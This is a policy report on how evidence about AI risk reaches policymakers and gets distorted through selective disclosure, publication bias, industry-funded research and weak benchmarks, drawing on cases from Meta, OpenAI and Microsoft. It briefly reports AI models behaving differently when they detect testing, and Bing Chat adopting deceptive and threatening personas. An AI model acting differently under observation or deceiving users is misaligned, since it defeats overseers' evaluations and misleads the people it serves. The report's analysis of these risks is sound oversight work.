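# Biased evidence on AI risk in policymaking, and how governments can gather more

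## How evidence about AI risk reaches policymakers

Evidence about AI risk consists of the test results, research findings, incident records and testimony that governments use to judge what harm AI systems do or could do. Much of it concerns general-purpose AI models, which can write text, program a computer, answer scientific questions and do many other tasks. The companies that train the most capable of these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are known as frontier developers. Laws identify them by the computing power they use in training, their revenue, or both. Frontier developers produce much of the evidence about their own products, so an official who wants to know whether a new model could help an amateur make a biological weapon will usually start with a document that the model's developer wrote.

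### Who decides, and what they decide

Here, "policymakers" means legislators, who write statutes; regulators, who turn statutes into detailed rules and enforce them; and ministries, which draft bills and set government policy. How they divide the work varies. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) explains that in the United States, Congress has long left much of the detail to federal agencies. An agency generally has to publish a proposed rule, invite public comments, and consider them before issuing the final version. States also legislate. California's governor asked a group of academics for advice in September 2024, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) sets out how the state might get better information before it regulates further.

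Policymakers decide what developers may build or release (substantive regulation) and how developers work, such as whether they must document, test and report (process regulation). *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) illustrates the difference with food, where banning an ingredient is substantive regulation and requiring nutrition facts on packets is process regulation. A mistaken ban deprives people of a useful product, while a mistaken filing requirement mostly gives a company extra paperwork, so the two need not rest on equally strong evidence, though how much either needs is disputed. Policymakers also have to decide which companies a rule covers, whether existing liability law is already sufficient, and whether a particular event calls for an investigation.

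Policymakers usually have to decide how to respond to AI risks early, while the evidence is still thin. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a survey of the science with advisers from more than 30 countries, calls this an "evidence dilemma". A government may entrench a useless rule if it acts on thin evidence, but waiting may leave people exposed to the harm.

### The channels

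| Channel | What it carries | Who chooses the contents |
|---|---|---|
| Developers' documents | System cards (also called model cards), which describe a model's tests, risks and safeguards; safety frameworks; private reports to regulators | The developer, within whatever the law requires |
| Research papers | Experiments and surveys from universities and company laboratories | The authors, and often their employers or funders |
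| Testimony, lobbying and written comments | Arguments, with or without sources | Whoever has the time and money to take part |
| Third-party evaluation | Tests by people the developer does not employ | The tester, within the access that the developer allows |
| Incident reports | Accounts, sent to an authority, of events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did | Whoever files the report |
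| Staff who speak out | Internal documents and first-hand accounts | The employee |
| Official statistics | Government surveys and counts | The statistical agency |

Developers' documents contain the most technical detail. Until recently, they were almost entirely voluntary. Bengio and colleagues counted twelve companies that published or updated a safety framework in 2025, and most such efforts were still voluntary in February 2026. More places are now imposing reporting duties, which are legal obligations to give specified information to a government or the public. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) lists the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act as sources of both public frameworks and private reports to regulators.

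Outside testers could check some of this, but they need the developer to give them access and sometimes to refrain from taking action against them. A safe harbour, a promise not to sue or ban good-faith testers for their tests, would remove one obstacle. But training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so an independent group still could not build its own copy to check a result. Bengio and colleagues add that the leading companies have internal systems more capable than anything the public can use.

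A US agency can also invite views and evidence through a call for comments, which nobody is obliged to answer. A binding information request is a formal demand to a named company, with penalties for refusal or false answers. Lobbyists can approach policymakers without being invited. Wei, Ezell and colleagues (2024) interviewed experts about how the AI industry exerts influence for *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*. Agenda-setting came up in 15 of 17 interviews, advocacy in 13 and the management of information in nine. These counts reflect the experts' concerns and don't measure how much each channel affects legislation.

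The evidence is thinnest in the last rows of the table. For AI-assisted scams and fake intimate imagery, Bengio and colleagues find many documented cases but little systematic data on how common or severe they are. Press coverage fills some of the gap. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) treats media-reported incidents, which the OECD has studied, as an early warning rather than a measure of harm, because coverage of a theme varies with editors' attention.

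### One finding, five steps

Bengio and colleagues describe an experiment in which models tuned to sound warmer became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as giving unsafe medical advice. If a developer retrains its chatbot this way, an official can act on evidence of such errors only after they occur, someone notices them and writes them down, the developer or an insider releases that record, and the official understands it.

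Evidence of an AI risk can be missed at the first step, because the failure may not occur during testing. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use, according to Bengio and colleagues, and can behave differently in the two. Testing can also miss rare failures, so a clean record is weak evidence of safety if the conditions for failure have not yet come up. Casper and colleagues note that the space shuttle Challenger flew nine times without disaster before it exploded in 1986, and that engineers discounted the warnings partly because of that record.

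Next, someone has to notice the problem. The warm models in the experiment scored about as well on standard benchmarks as their more reliable counterparts, so a developer who looked only at benchmarks would have missed it. Developers also routinely collect data on users through their products. Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues (2025) argue in *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* that this makes technology companies more likely than most to come across harm in the ordinary course of business. But a slight bias in the words a chatbot associates with one group of people is harder to spot in those data than a slur.

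The law can discourage companies from keeping written evidence of risks. Casper and colleagues quote a legal publisher's guidance warning companies that an engineer's helpful email about a design flaw may later count against them in court. Bak-Coleman and colleagues report a more serious allegation by four Meta employees, who told the US Congress that company lawyers had advised researchers not to gather sensitive data, including data on children who used its virtual-reality headsets, to avoid trouble with regulators. The employees also said that Meta deleted evidence of harm. Meta replied that any deletions would have protected the privacy of minors. If nobody records a finding, it is hard to recover because later investigators have no document to demand.

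Even if the chatbot team writes a memo, it may not become public. Staff at technology companies generally work under non-disclosure agreements and need approval to publish, which a company may see no reason to grant. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing Chat assistant threatened users in 2023. Some reasons for silence are legitimate, such as protecting trade secrets or security, while others concern liability. Participants in the workshop behind *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) suggested that without legal protection, companies may have strong reasons to suppress information that would help others see a risk. An employee can release the memo anyway, but may face retaliation. The University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how ‘Big AI’ influences AI laws and oversight* lists retaliation against whistleblowers and researchers among the industry's tactics.

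A published finding still has to reach someone who can use it. *DOCKET* (2026), a dataset of US rulemaking, holds 42.3 million public comments from the ten years to 2026. At least seven federal agencies report using AI tools to help analyse the comments they receive, and it is unclear which comments a person then reads. Politics also affects which research gets used. Tran and colleagues cite work by Furnas and colleagues on the science that congressional committees and think tanks use, which found that only 5% of the papers cited were cited by both parties' sides. Our medical-advice study could be familiar to one committee's staff and unknown to another's. Policymakers may also read a finding without acting on it. In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe an "impact gap" between the information that developers disclose about training data and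 any change in what developers do or the public understands.

Modest losses at each step compound. If seven in ten findings survived each of the four steps after the first, about a quarter would reach an official (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.24). The seven in ten is an invented figure, and nobody has measured the real rates. Bias in which findings are lost is a greater worry than how many are lost. If awkward findings drop out more often than welcome ones, the findings that reach officials are a misleading sample of the whole.

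### How the picture gets distorted

Information asymmetry means that the developer knows things about its system that the policymaker does not. For example, a developer knows what safety problems came up in training and how the model performed in internal tests, while the policymaker knows only what the developer has passed on. This need not involve bad faith, since every manufacturer knows its product better than its regulator does.

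A company can use that advantage to disclose selectively, releasing true information that is favourable to it and withholding the rest. For example, Meta published research on how Facebook helps people through grief and gets voters to the polls, while its internal research on Instagram's harm to teenagers' mental health became public through a leak.

Publication bias occurs when some kinds of result are published more often than others across a body of research, regardless of what is true. This can happen without anyone planning it. For example, Facebook employees published a paper reporting that hate speech fell after the platform banned several key accounts, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no published Facebook study of an intervention that failed. Someone who read only the published studies would conclude that such measures work, but might not conclude this from the company's files.

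Information capture is influence that a party gains over a regulator by controlling or flooding the information the regulator relies on. In *Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture*, Wagner (2010) emphasized flooding, arguing that US administrative law does little to filter incoming information, so participants have every reason to send too much. For example, a trade association might answer a draft rule with several thousand pages of technical objections, all of which the agency must consider. Whether this happens in AI policy is less clear, since Tran and colleagues found little sign of it in public comments taken alone.

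Selective disclosure can mislead without anyone lying. Bak-Coleman and colleagues grant that each of Meta's favourable findings may well be true. Similarly, a developer could run twenty safety tests, get worrying results on three, and publish an accurate account of only the other seventeen. Readers would come away with a false idea of the model. Fraud and plain deception are different. Bommasani and colleagues describe how ExxonMobil's researchers modelled future warming with 63% to 83% accuracy while the company publicly called such projections uncertain. An investigator can expose that sort of conduct by comparing the company's public and private statements. Selective disclosure involves no false statement, so the investigator has to ask what else the company measured.

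### Distortion in both directions

AI developers sometimes disclose risks from their own models. In April 2025, OpenAI wrote in the system card for o3 and o4-mini that the models were on the cusp of being able to meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. This is awkward for a company to admit, but it is also a claim that its models are very good at biology, which investors and customers may be glad to hear. Readers cannot tell from the statement alone whether it is candour or advertising, though the test results behind it might help them judge.

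Alarm can also shape rules. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers rushing to protect the public from a perceived technological threat may enable regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes regulation to benefit itself. Tran and colleagues point to research by Yew and Judge in which technical claims about AI safety steer oversight towards voluntary standards that suit AI firms. A heavy licensing scheme could also suit large developers if small rivals cannot afford to comply. Experts interviewed by Wei and colleagues feared weak or absent rules, but also rules that over-emphasise some goals at the expense of others.

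People outside AI companies also select the evidence they present. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which argues against a central government regulator, lists education, healthcare, finance, law and the media among the entrenched interests that AI threatens, and any of them may have reason to stress its dangers. Campaigners often act as what Tran and colleagues call issue advocates, presenting evidence that narrows the choice towards the policy they favour. Safety researchers can be selective too. Casper and colleagues, who want more process regulation, print remarks by sceptics of AI rules next to old statements that cast doubt on the case for action over tobacco and climate change, and invite the reader to guess which is which. The remarks are strikingly similar, but Casper and colleagues chose them for that similarity. Bommasani and colleagues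 draw on the same two industries but say they do not mean to attribute the same motives to AI companies. Leaked documents are also a selected sample, because a troubled employee takes the ones that show harm. Bak-Coleman and colleagues infer from several leaks that much more research remains hidden, and they may be right, but the amount cannot be estimated from the leaks.

Policymakers can ask the same questions of a developer's system card and a campaigner's dossier, and it helps to take them in order. They can first compare what the source has published with what it must know, and check who paid for the research and whose submissions the agency read. After adjusting their estimate for results that were probably never published, they can decide whether the evidence is enough to act on, and for which kind of rule. They can gather what is missing through reporting duties, incident reports,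 formal demands, protected insiders, or tests run by someone other than the developer. Once a reporting rule is in force, they can check whether the information it brings in is true and whether anyone uses it.

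## Comparing what developers publish with what they know

A reader who starts with a developer's document tends to check the tests in it and forget to ask about any others, so it is better to work out first what the company must know. The procedure has four steps:

1. List what the company must know about the system, given how it builds, tests and sells it.
2. Mark which of those items it has released, and in how much detail.
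3. Ask why the rest is missing.
4. Take each claim in the document and ask what the company tested, and whether that test supports the claim.

### What the company must know

Developers learn some of the things on this list just by doing business. A company that trained a model knows roughly how much computing power it used and where the data came from. It has the results of whatever tests it ran, probably on several versions of the model. Once it has customers, it also has their complaints and a record of the fixes.

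An official who wants a fuller list can use the 15 objectives for AI regulation that Casper and colleagues propose. Nine of these only require developers to document something, such as a model's intended uses, internal risk assessments, security measures, shutdown procedures, or what they have learned from monitoring the system after release. The list works as a checklist even where no law requires the documentation. Some items will be blank because the company never did the work, which is also useful to know.

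Bing Chat is a good case to practise on because Microsoft never publicly explained why the chatbot threatened users. Microsoft announced it in February 2023 as an assistant for browsing the web. It was usually helpful but sometimes adopted angsty, deceptive or aggressive personas. Microsoft then patched the problem.

Outsiders still don't know what caused the behaviour, but Microsoft had the model, the test results from before the launch and a record of what it changed afterwards. It presumably also had a working theory of what had gone wrong, since it set about fixing the problem. A useful report would have covered the technical and institutional choices behind the behaviour, including whether anyone saw the problem before launch and what they did about it. Casper and colleagues attribute Microsoft's silence to public relations, which is plausible but is an inference about motive. They concede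 that Bing Chat could not directly harm anyone, and worry more about a similar failure in a system that can act on its own.

### Marking what is public

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies out of 100 on what each disclosed about one flagship model. ("Foundation model" is another name for a general-purpose model.) The average score was 40.69, well below the 58 of 2024 and slightly above the 37 of 2023.

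Scores varied widely around the average. xAI and Midjourney each scored 14, and according to Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, neither shares any information about its training data, the risks of its models or what it does to reduce them. Almost none of the 13 companies discloses much about the environmental or social effects of its models. Stanford HAI concludes that disclosure depends mainly on how much each company cares about it, because no industry-wide incentive pushes companies to disclose more or less.

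Who a company sells to may also affect how much it discloses. Stanford CRFM's website *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* compares companies by business model. The four that sell to other businesses earned about five times as many points on average as the other nine for disclosing the resources that go into building a model. One possible reason is that corporate buyers ask more questions before they sign a contract.

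The scores are easy to over-read because they partly measure how much effort a company put into the exercise. Stanford CRFM's *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers* (2025) lists seven companies that submitted their own reports, including OpenAI, Google and Meta. The index team wrote the reports for the other six: Alibaba, Anthropic, DeepSeek, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI. Taking part can raise a company's score because it prompts the company to disclose more. In the 2024 round, developers disclosed previously unpublished information on an average of 16.6 indicators. The two lowest scorers in 2025 were among the six that did not submit reports.

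Some of the fall from 58 to about 41 may come from harder indicators and a different set of companies, because the team changed both between editions.

More fundamentally, the index gives points for disclosure, so a company that reports an alarming result can earn the same credit as one that reports a reassuring result. Officials can't tell from either score whether the test was any good or the model is safe. The index also can't count studies that nobody outside the company has heard of. Officials will usually learn more from the individual indicators than from the total. For example, they can check whether a company has published anything about its training data. But each indicator covers only one model at one date, and the 2025 edition scored models such as OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 3.

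### Research that stayed inside Meta

When a company has published nothing about a risk, outsiders can rarely tell whether it never studied the risk or withheld what it found. They know more than usual about Meta because several of its researchers took internal documents to the US government. The documents mostly concern children using virtual-reality headsets, but Meta also trains frontier models, and a company may handle unwelcome research in much the same way across its products.

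Meta says its headsets are for people aged 13 and over. Bak-Coleman and colleagues describe documents showing that staff worried as early as 2017 that younger children were lying about their age to use the headsets. TechRepublic's *Did Meta Cover Up Child Safety Risks in VR?* reports that an internal study in August 2021 found some adults were uncomfortable about meeting children in virtual reality. In March 2022 the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer-protection regulator, looked into whether Meta was complying with children's privacy law, and Meta set up an internal working group. In 2023 Meta introduced company-wide rules for research on social issues, which told staff to consider the risks of conducting and sharing research on sensitive topics.

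The researchers allege that these controls served to prevent bad news from being recorded. Bak-Coleman and colleagues count four researchers, while Whistleblower Aid (2025), which represents them, says six filed a disclosure with Congress, the FTC and the Securities and Exchange Commission. Two of them, Jason Sattizahn and Cayce Savage, testified on 9 September 2025 at the hearing recorded in the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Hidden Harms*. According to Inquirer's *Former Meta researchers testify company buried child safety studies*, company lawyers had been screening, editing and sometimes vetoing sensitive research since 2021.

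Sattizahn said that during an interview in Germany, a teenage boy told him that strangers had sexually propositioned the boy and a younger sibling on Meta's headsets. According to PBS's *Meta whistleblowers testify on child safety research before Senate Judiciary Committee*, Sattizahn said his supervisor then ordered the recording deleted. The local news outlet KMJ reports that Savage said Meta discouraged researchers from studying the risks to children, which let the company claim ignorance. She said her own work had still found bullying, sexual assault and demands for nude images.

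Meta rejects this account. SiliconANGLE (2025) reports that its spokesperson Dani Lever said the claims rested on a few examples "stitched together to fit a predetermined and false narrative", and that the company had approved nearly 180 studies on social issues in its virtual-reality division since early 2022. Another spokesperson, Andy Stone, said there had never been a blanket ban on research with young people. Meta said the 2023 rules kept research accurate and ensured that the company considered the findings in its other decisions. Sattizahn dismissed the replies as dishonest in his written answers to senators, *Questions for the Record for Jason Sattizahn* (2025).

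Much of what the two sides say is compatible. A company can approve 180 studies while refusing or rewriting the most awkward ones, and managers can discourage research case by case without a blanket ban. The figure of 180 would be more informative alongside the number of proposals Meta turned down and the number of reports its lawyers altered. The leaked documents can't supply those numbers either, because they are also a selection.

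A full list of proposals, showing the lawyers' changes, would do much to settle the question. Senators asked for something close to this a week after the hearing. *Blackburn Leads Bipartisan Colleagues in Demanding Answers from Meta* (2025), from the Office of Senator Marsha Blackburn, describes a letter to Mark Zuckerberg demanding all internal research on safety risks to under-13s and Meta's procedures for reviewing research proposals.

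### The dispute among OpenAI's economists

The evidence about OpenAI is thinner and comes largely from unnamed sources. eWeek's *OpenAI Researcher Leaves, Accusing Company of Silencing Research* (2025) summarises a December 2025 WIRED report that the company had become reluctant to publish research on the economic harm AI might do, such as job losses. The sources said OpenAI preferred favourable results, such as a finding that its AI saves users 40 to 60 minutes a day. Tom Cunningham, an OpenAI economist, left in September and described in a farewell message a tension between doing serious research and acting as the company's "de facto advocacy arm". At least one other member of his team also left.

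OpenAI denies suppressing research. Its spokesperson said that it had expanded its economic work since hiring its first chief economist, Aaron Chatterji. After Cunningham left, the chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, wrote to staff that he was not against discussing hard subjects, but that a company that puts AI into the world should take responsibility for the outcomes as well as study them. This could mean that OpenAI should fix problems as well as describe them, or that researchers should hold back a problem until the company has something to offer. An economist waiting for permission to publish might well have read it the second way.

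Miles Brundage, who had led policy research at OpenAI, left in October 2024, partly because of constraints on publishing. In *Why I'm Leaving OpenAI and What I'm Doing Next*, he explains that so many people now reviewed the company's output from so many angles that he found it hard to publish on everything he cared about. He thought it reasonable for a company to set some limits, and had helped write OpenAI's policy on them. His other reasons for leaving included a wish to be less biased. His account supports the claim that review was burdensome, but not the stronger claim that OpenAI buried particular findings.

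The economists' reporting line may have added to the pressure. They had belonged to Brundage's group and moved to Chatterji's when Brundage left. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Accused of Self-Censoring Research That Paints AI In a Bad Light* notes that Chatterji reports to Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer and a veteran of political damage control. A researcher whose manager reports to Lehane could easily become cautious without being told to.

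Neither eWeek nor Gizmodo identifies a paper that OpenAI blocked, and the company has since published on the disputed subject. OpenAI's *Modeling an AI jobs transition* (2026) sorts 921 occupations, covering 148 million US jobs, by whether they face automation, reorganisation, growth or little change. Its publication counts against the idea that job losses are off limits. But OpenAI released the study through its global affairs section, with the message that early evidence shows no simple pattern of displacement, so the release doesn't rule out unpublished drafts that are less comfortable for the company. For now, an official could reasonably treat OpenAI's economic papers as real research that the company screened before publication, and ask what else its economists submitted for review.

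### Why some risks never reach paper

Meta and OpenAI had research to argue over, but companies also have a reason to avoid creating any. Each side in a US lawsuit can force the other to hand over relevant internal documents through a process called discovery, which is why lawyers warn about engineers' emails.

The warnings have some basis. Casper and colleagues cite *Grimshaw v. Ford*, which a California appeals court decided in 1981. The case arose after another car hit a Ford Pinto from behind and the Pinto caught fire. Ford's crash tests had shown that the fuel tank was vulnerable, and the company had estimated what it would cost to protect it. That evidence helped persuade the jury that Ford had known about the danger and sold the car anyway. If Ford had never run the tests, it would have been harder to prove that the company knew, but its customers would have been no safer.

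Voluntary disclosure does little to counter this incentive, because companies can choose what to disclose. Casper and colleagues want governments to require the documents and let courts compare a defendant's records with those of its competitors. A missing risk assessment would then count against the company. Developers may object that the paperwork would lead to more lawsuits and stricter rules. Casper and colleagues accept that this can happen, but reply that it would happen because the information had persuaded people to act. A more practical worry is that staff who know a court may read their assessments will write them with the court in mind and say as little as they can.

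Officials should therefore not take a company's having few written records of a risk as proof that nobody there knew about it. A company's actions can reveal what it was worried about. Meta added protections for users aged 13 to 17 to its headsets in 2023, which suggests that someone there thought those users needed protecting, whatever the research reports said. But companies also add safeguards in response to questions from regulators or journalists, so officials should ask what prompted the change.

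### Telling a good reason from a pretext

Developers have good reasons to withhold some information. A detailed account of how a model helped with a dangerous experiment could help someone repeat it, and a full description of a company's defences could help someone break in. Training methods are valuable trade secrets, and chat logs contain people's private information. Brundage, writing as he left the industry, still wanted companies to find ways to demonstrate safety while protecting intellectual property that is valuable and open to misuse. He compared the problem to arms control, where countries must prove they are complying without revealing their secrets.

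The most useful check is whether a company's reason for withholding information covers everything it has withheld. A risk of misuse may justify leaving out the steps of a test, but rarely the fact that it took place, how many people took part, or whether the model passed. Meta's concern for the privacy of minors could justify deleting a recording of a child, but reporting that a teenager described being propositioned would not identify anyone.

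An official can also offer to receive the material in confidence. Casper and colleagues suggest giving the public redacted documents and the authorities complete ones, with only high-level information about security measures. A company worried about competitors should find this much easier to accept than publication. If it still refuses, it ought to explain why. Perhaps it doubts that the agency can keep the documents safe, which can be a fair concern, and officials can address it by reading the documents on the company's premises.

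Comparing a developer with its competitors also helps show what it could publish. In the 2024 transparency index, at least one developer earned the point on 96 of the 100 indicators, and several did on 89. Very few of these items are therefore impossible to publish, though some disclosures may be more costly for one company than for another with a different business.

Officials can also check whether the company applies its reason for withholding information evenly. A developer that uses customer data to calculate how many minutes its product saves can't easily argue that privacy prevents it from calculating how often the product gives dangerous advice. A company can have a sincere reason and still welcome the result, so officials don't need to decide whether it is acting in bad faith and can simply limit the exemption to what the reason covers.

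### Whether the test supports the claim

*Validating Claims About AI*, a Stanford HAI policy brief by Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), gives policymakers three questions to ask about what a company has published: what exactly is the company claiming, what did it test, and do the two match?

The first question is harder than it looks because only some claims are about things a tester can measure directly, such as accuracy at arithmetic. The brief calls these criteria. Other claims are about abstractions, or constructs, such as intelligence, which a tester can assess only indirectly, by measuring other things. A high score on a maths test is good evidence that a model can serve as a calculator, but poor evidence that it is intelligent.

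Salaudeen and colleagues apply this to GPQA, a respected benchmark of 448 graduate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Experts with PhDs answer only 65% of them correctly, so a high score is impressive. They consider three claims that a developer might base on such a score. The narrowest is that the model can answer specialised multiple-choice questions in those three sciences, and the benchmark mostly supports this. A wider claim, that it can answer graduate-level questions across specialised scientific fields, needs more evidence because GPQA includes no medicine or engineering and no open-ended questions. The widest is that the model can reason at graduate level in general, and GPQA largely fails to support this.

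The brief judges the match using five kinds of validity, and a test can fall short on each. The test may leave out important cases (content validity) or disagree with an established measure of the same thing (criterion validity). It may measure something other than what was intended, such as skill at taking tests (construct validity), or its results may not carry over to other settings (external validity). People may also use the results in harmful ways, such as putting certain groups at a disadvantage (consequential validity). A non-specialist can usually spot missing cases and results that don't carry over, but it often takes an expert to tell that a test is measuring the wrong thing.

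The same questions are useful for almost any published claim. The table applies them to one common interpretation of GPQA and three company claims, using details from Salaudeen and colleagues, SiliconANGLE, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues.

| Claim | What was tested or counted | Result given | Result missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models reason at graduate level | 448 multiple-choice questions in three sciences | Share answered correctly | Open-ended problems, other fields, reasoning outside science |
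| Facebook's ban on several key accounts reduced hate speech | Hate speech after the 2020 ban | A substantial fall | How far it would have fallen anyway, as it did on other platforms; other measures Facebook tried |
| Users' fact-checking notes on Twitter (now X) curb misinformation | Engagement with a post after a note appeared | Engagement fell | Sharing before the note appeared, which was most of it |
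| Meta supports research on social issues in virtual reality | Studies approved since early 2022 | Nearly 180 | Proposals refused, reports altered, and what the studies found |

The last column lists what an official should ask the company for. None of these gaps proves the claim false. Facebook's ban may well have worked, but the published result would look much the same if it hadn't.

Readers should also check how strong a result had to be before the company counted it. Bak-Coleman and colleagues found that Meta's researchers used a lenient statistical threshold in a study of Facebook's benefits to well-being. They accepted a result if chance alone would produce one at least as strong less than 10% of the time (p < 0.1). Studies of possible harm to the 2020 US election, which Meta's staff ran with outside academics, used a stricter method that corrects for testing many things at once. In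 one of these, people who left the platform cast 2.6% fewer votes for Donald Trump. The correction raised the p-value from 0.015 to 0.076, and the researchers reported no significant effect. Either value would have passed the threshold in the well-being study. Correcting for many tests is good practice, so the well-being study's lenient threshold is the bigger problem.

Claims about safety need the same treatment as claims about ability. Casper and colleagues cite a study by Ren and colleagues, which found that many benchmarks meant to measure whether a model is harmless mostly tracked its general capability. A developer could therefore report better safety scores with each new model without making any of them safer.

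A system card's warnings can be as hard to interpret as its reassurances. For example, OpenAI warned that o3 and o4-mini might soon help novices create known biological threats. Written questions about biology could show that a model can supply the relevant facts, but not that a novice could use them in a laboratory. A more direct test would give one group of novices the model and another group only a search engine, then compare how far each got with a harmless practical task. Officials reading such a card should check who took part, what the comparison group had, and whether the developer tested the model with its safeguards on or off. They should ask the developer for any of these details that the card omits.

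## Checking who funds the research and which questions go unstudied

Research on an AI risk can lean one way even if every paper is sound, because someone chose which questions to fund and which data to share. For each important study, it helps to find out who paid, who supplied the data and computing power, who had to approve publication, which outcome the researchers measured, and how long they measured it. Officials can then look for questions nobody studied, which is harder.

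### Reading a study for slant

Social media research offers the clearest examples, since outsiders have long needed the platforms' data to do it. Meta's staff and outside academics ran a set of experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election. The independent rapporteur who oversaw the work called it "independence by permission". Bak-Coleman and colleagues report that two academics with existing ties to Meta led the outside team, that they could recruit only people who had worked with Meta on an earlier data-sharing project, and that Meta had to approve every experimental design.

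The earlier project shows why it matters who supplies the data. Academics waited almost two years for Meta's dataset, and several papers had come out before anyone discovered that it lacked nearly half of the users with identified political preferences. Nothing suggests that Meta left them out on purpose, but the researchers had no second source to check the dataset against.

During the election experiments, Meta also introduced 63 temporary measures that reduced harmful content on its platforms. The published papers did not mention these measures, so reviewers assumed the experiments had taken place on Facebook as it normally operates. Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare this to fitting air filters to a factory only while someone measures its pollution.

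Short studies can also miss harm. Many experiments ask people to leave a platform for a few weeks and then look for an improvement. If depression or extremism builds up over years of use, a few weeks away may not undo it, and the participants' friends are still on the platform. Finding no effect in such a study is therefore weak evidence against long-term harm. A month-long trial of a companion chatbot would have the same limitation.

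Bak-Coleman and colleagues call this design bias, meaning that researchers make choices that favour one result, even if they report everything they did. In one of their examples, researchers used a lenient statistical threshold for Facebook's benefits to well-being and a stricter one for its effect on votes. This example is less convincing than their others, because the well-being paper dates from 2010 and the voting paper from 2024, and social scientists became much stricter about correcting for multiple tests in between. The outside academics may also have wanted the correction. A fairer comparison would use studies of benefits and harms from the same years. In the meantime, an official can ask whether each result would pass the other study's threshold.

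### Paying for convenient questions

A company can shape a field without interfering in any study or relying on dishonest scientists. Scientists differ in their methods and hunches, so the company can fund the ones whose work already suits it. They then publish more, get better jobs, and eventually referee other people's papers. Philosophers of science have modelled this formally, and Bak-Coleman and colleagues give a real case from cardiology. Drug companies backed scientists whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective, and the funding often made those scientists prominent.

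Distraction research draws attention to another cause of the same harm. Coca-Cola has funded extensive research on obesity and lack of exercise, and tobacco companies promoted research on asbestos and lung cancer. The tactic works because lack of exercise and asbestos are real causes of harm. Technology companies have tended to draw attention to their users' behaviour. In one study, Facebook argued that users were more responsible than its algorithm for polarisation, and Google, Facebook and Twitter all funded or assisted research on labels that discourage people from sharing bad content. An AI equivalent might be many studies on how people trust chatbots too much and none on how developers train chatbots to please users.

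*Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues, 2026) examined industry ties in 295 papers from *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and their sister journals. In 49% of the papers, at least one author had recently worked for, worked with or taken money from Meta, X, Google or Microsoft, but only 20% of the papers disclosed any such tie. A tenth of the authors accounted for 79% of the total years of industry support.

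Industry ties were unusually common in research on why people share misinformation and unusually rare in research on how platforms behave. This fits the idea that industry influence distracts from the platforms' own conduct. But ties were neither unusually common nor unusually rare in the other three topics, including mental health, and the study doesn't show whether company money drew researchers to a topic or went to people already working on it. It also didn't test whether researchers with ties reached different conclusions.

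The study estimates that about 80% of the papers had at least one author, editor or reviewer with an industry tie. This estimate is uncertain because it extrapolates from 82 reviewers who agreed to be named. The figure for authors is more likely to be too low. When the researchers checked editors' CVs, they found that public records showed only 14% of the years in which a company funded the editors. The researchers also declare small industry ties of their own. Google and Meta covered conference accommodation for two of them, and Microsoft has funded their research centre.

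### Counting industry's part in AI research

The best-known figures on who funds AI researchers are now mostly of historical interest. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked up the funding of 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 52% had received money directly from a large technology company, and 84% had some financial tie to one, including a student fellowship or a past job. Of the 33 who had written about AI ethics, 32 had such a tie.

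The direct funding of the other 118 professors is unknown, so the true share could be anywhere from 29% to 73%. All four departments are also elite, and elite departments attract more company money than most. A tie could be as slight as an internship many years earlier, which might not affect a professor's work.

Casper and colleagues rely on a different kind of count. Birhane and co-authors counted the values that machine learning papers promote. Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), describes how the team took 100 highly cited papers from two leading conferences, NeurIPS and ICML, in 2008, 2009, 2018 and 2019, and marked the values in over 3,500 sentences. Two people read 40% of the papers independently and agreed well. Performance values appeared far more often than user rights and ethical principles. Casper and colleagues conclude that the field may be disposed to produce more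 evidence of AI's benefits than of its harms. This is plausible, but a paper that introduces a faster algorithm will naturally discuss speed, and the sample ends in 2019, before chatbots became consumer products.

More recent studies measure different things. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (Bosten and Kleinberg, 2025) examined authors' employers in natural language processing, the field that produced chatbots. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch and Ruas, 2025) searched papers' acknowledgements for company funding. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared the safety research of five companies and six US universities. The *AI Index Report 2026* (Stanford HAI, 2026) tracks who builds the most notable models.

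| Source | What it counts | Result | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bosten and Kleinberg | Language-processing papers with at least one company-affiliated author | 27.65% of 58,687 papers since 2000; over a third in 2024 | Misses grants and borrowed computing power |
| Gnewuch and Ruas | Papers at ten leading AI conferences that acknowledge company funding | 11% in 2020, 9% in 2022 | Misses funding that authors don't mention; ends in 2022 |
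| Strauss and colleagues | Safety and reliability papers on generative AI, January 2020 to March 2025 | 383 from companies, 795 from universities | Covers only 11 institutions |
| Stanford HAI | Notable models released in 2025 | 87 of 95 from industry, one from academia | Depends on a hand-picked list of models |

People can make industry's role look smaller by quoting the 9% or larger by quoting the third. Both figures can be right, because a Google employee doesn't need a grant from Google and so has none to acknowledge. Only 2.68% of all the language-processing papers were written by company staff alone, so most of the papers with company authors also had academic ones.

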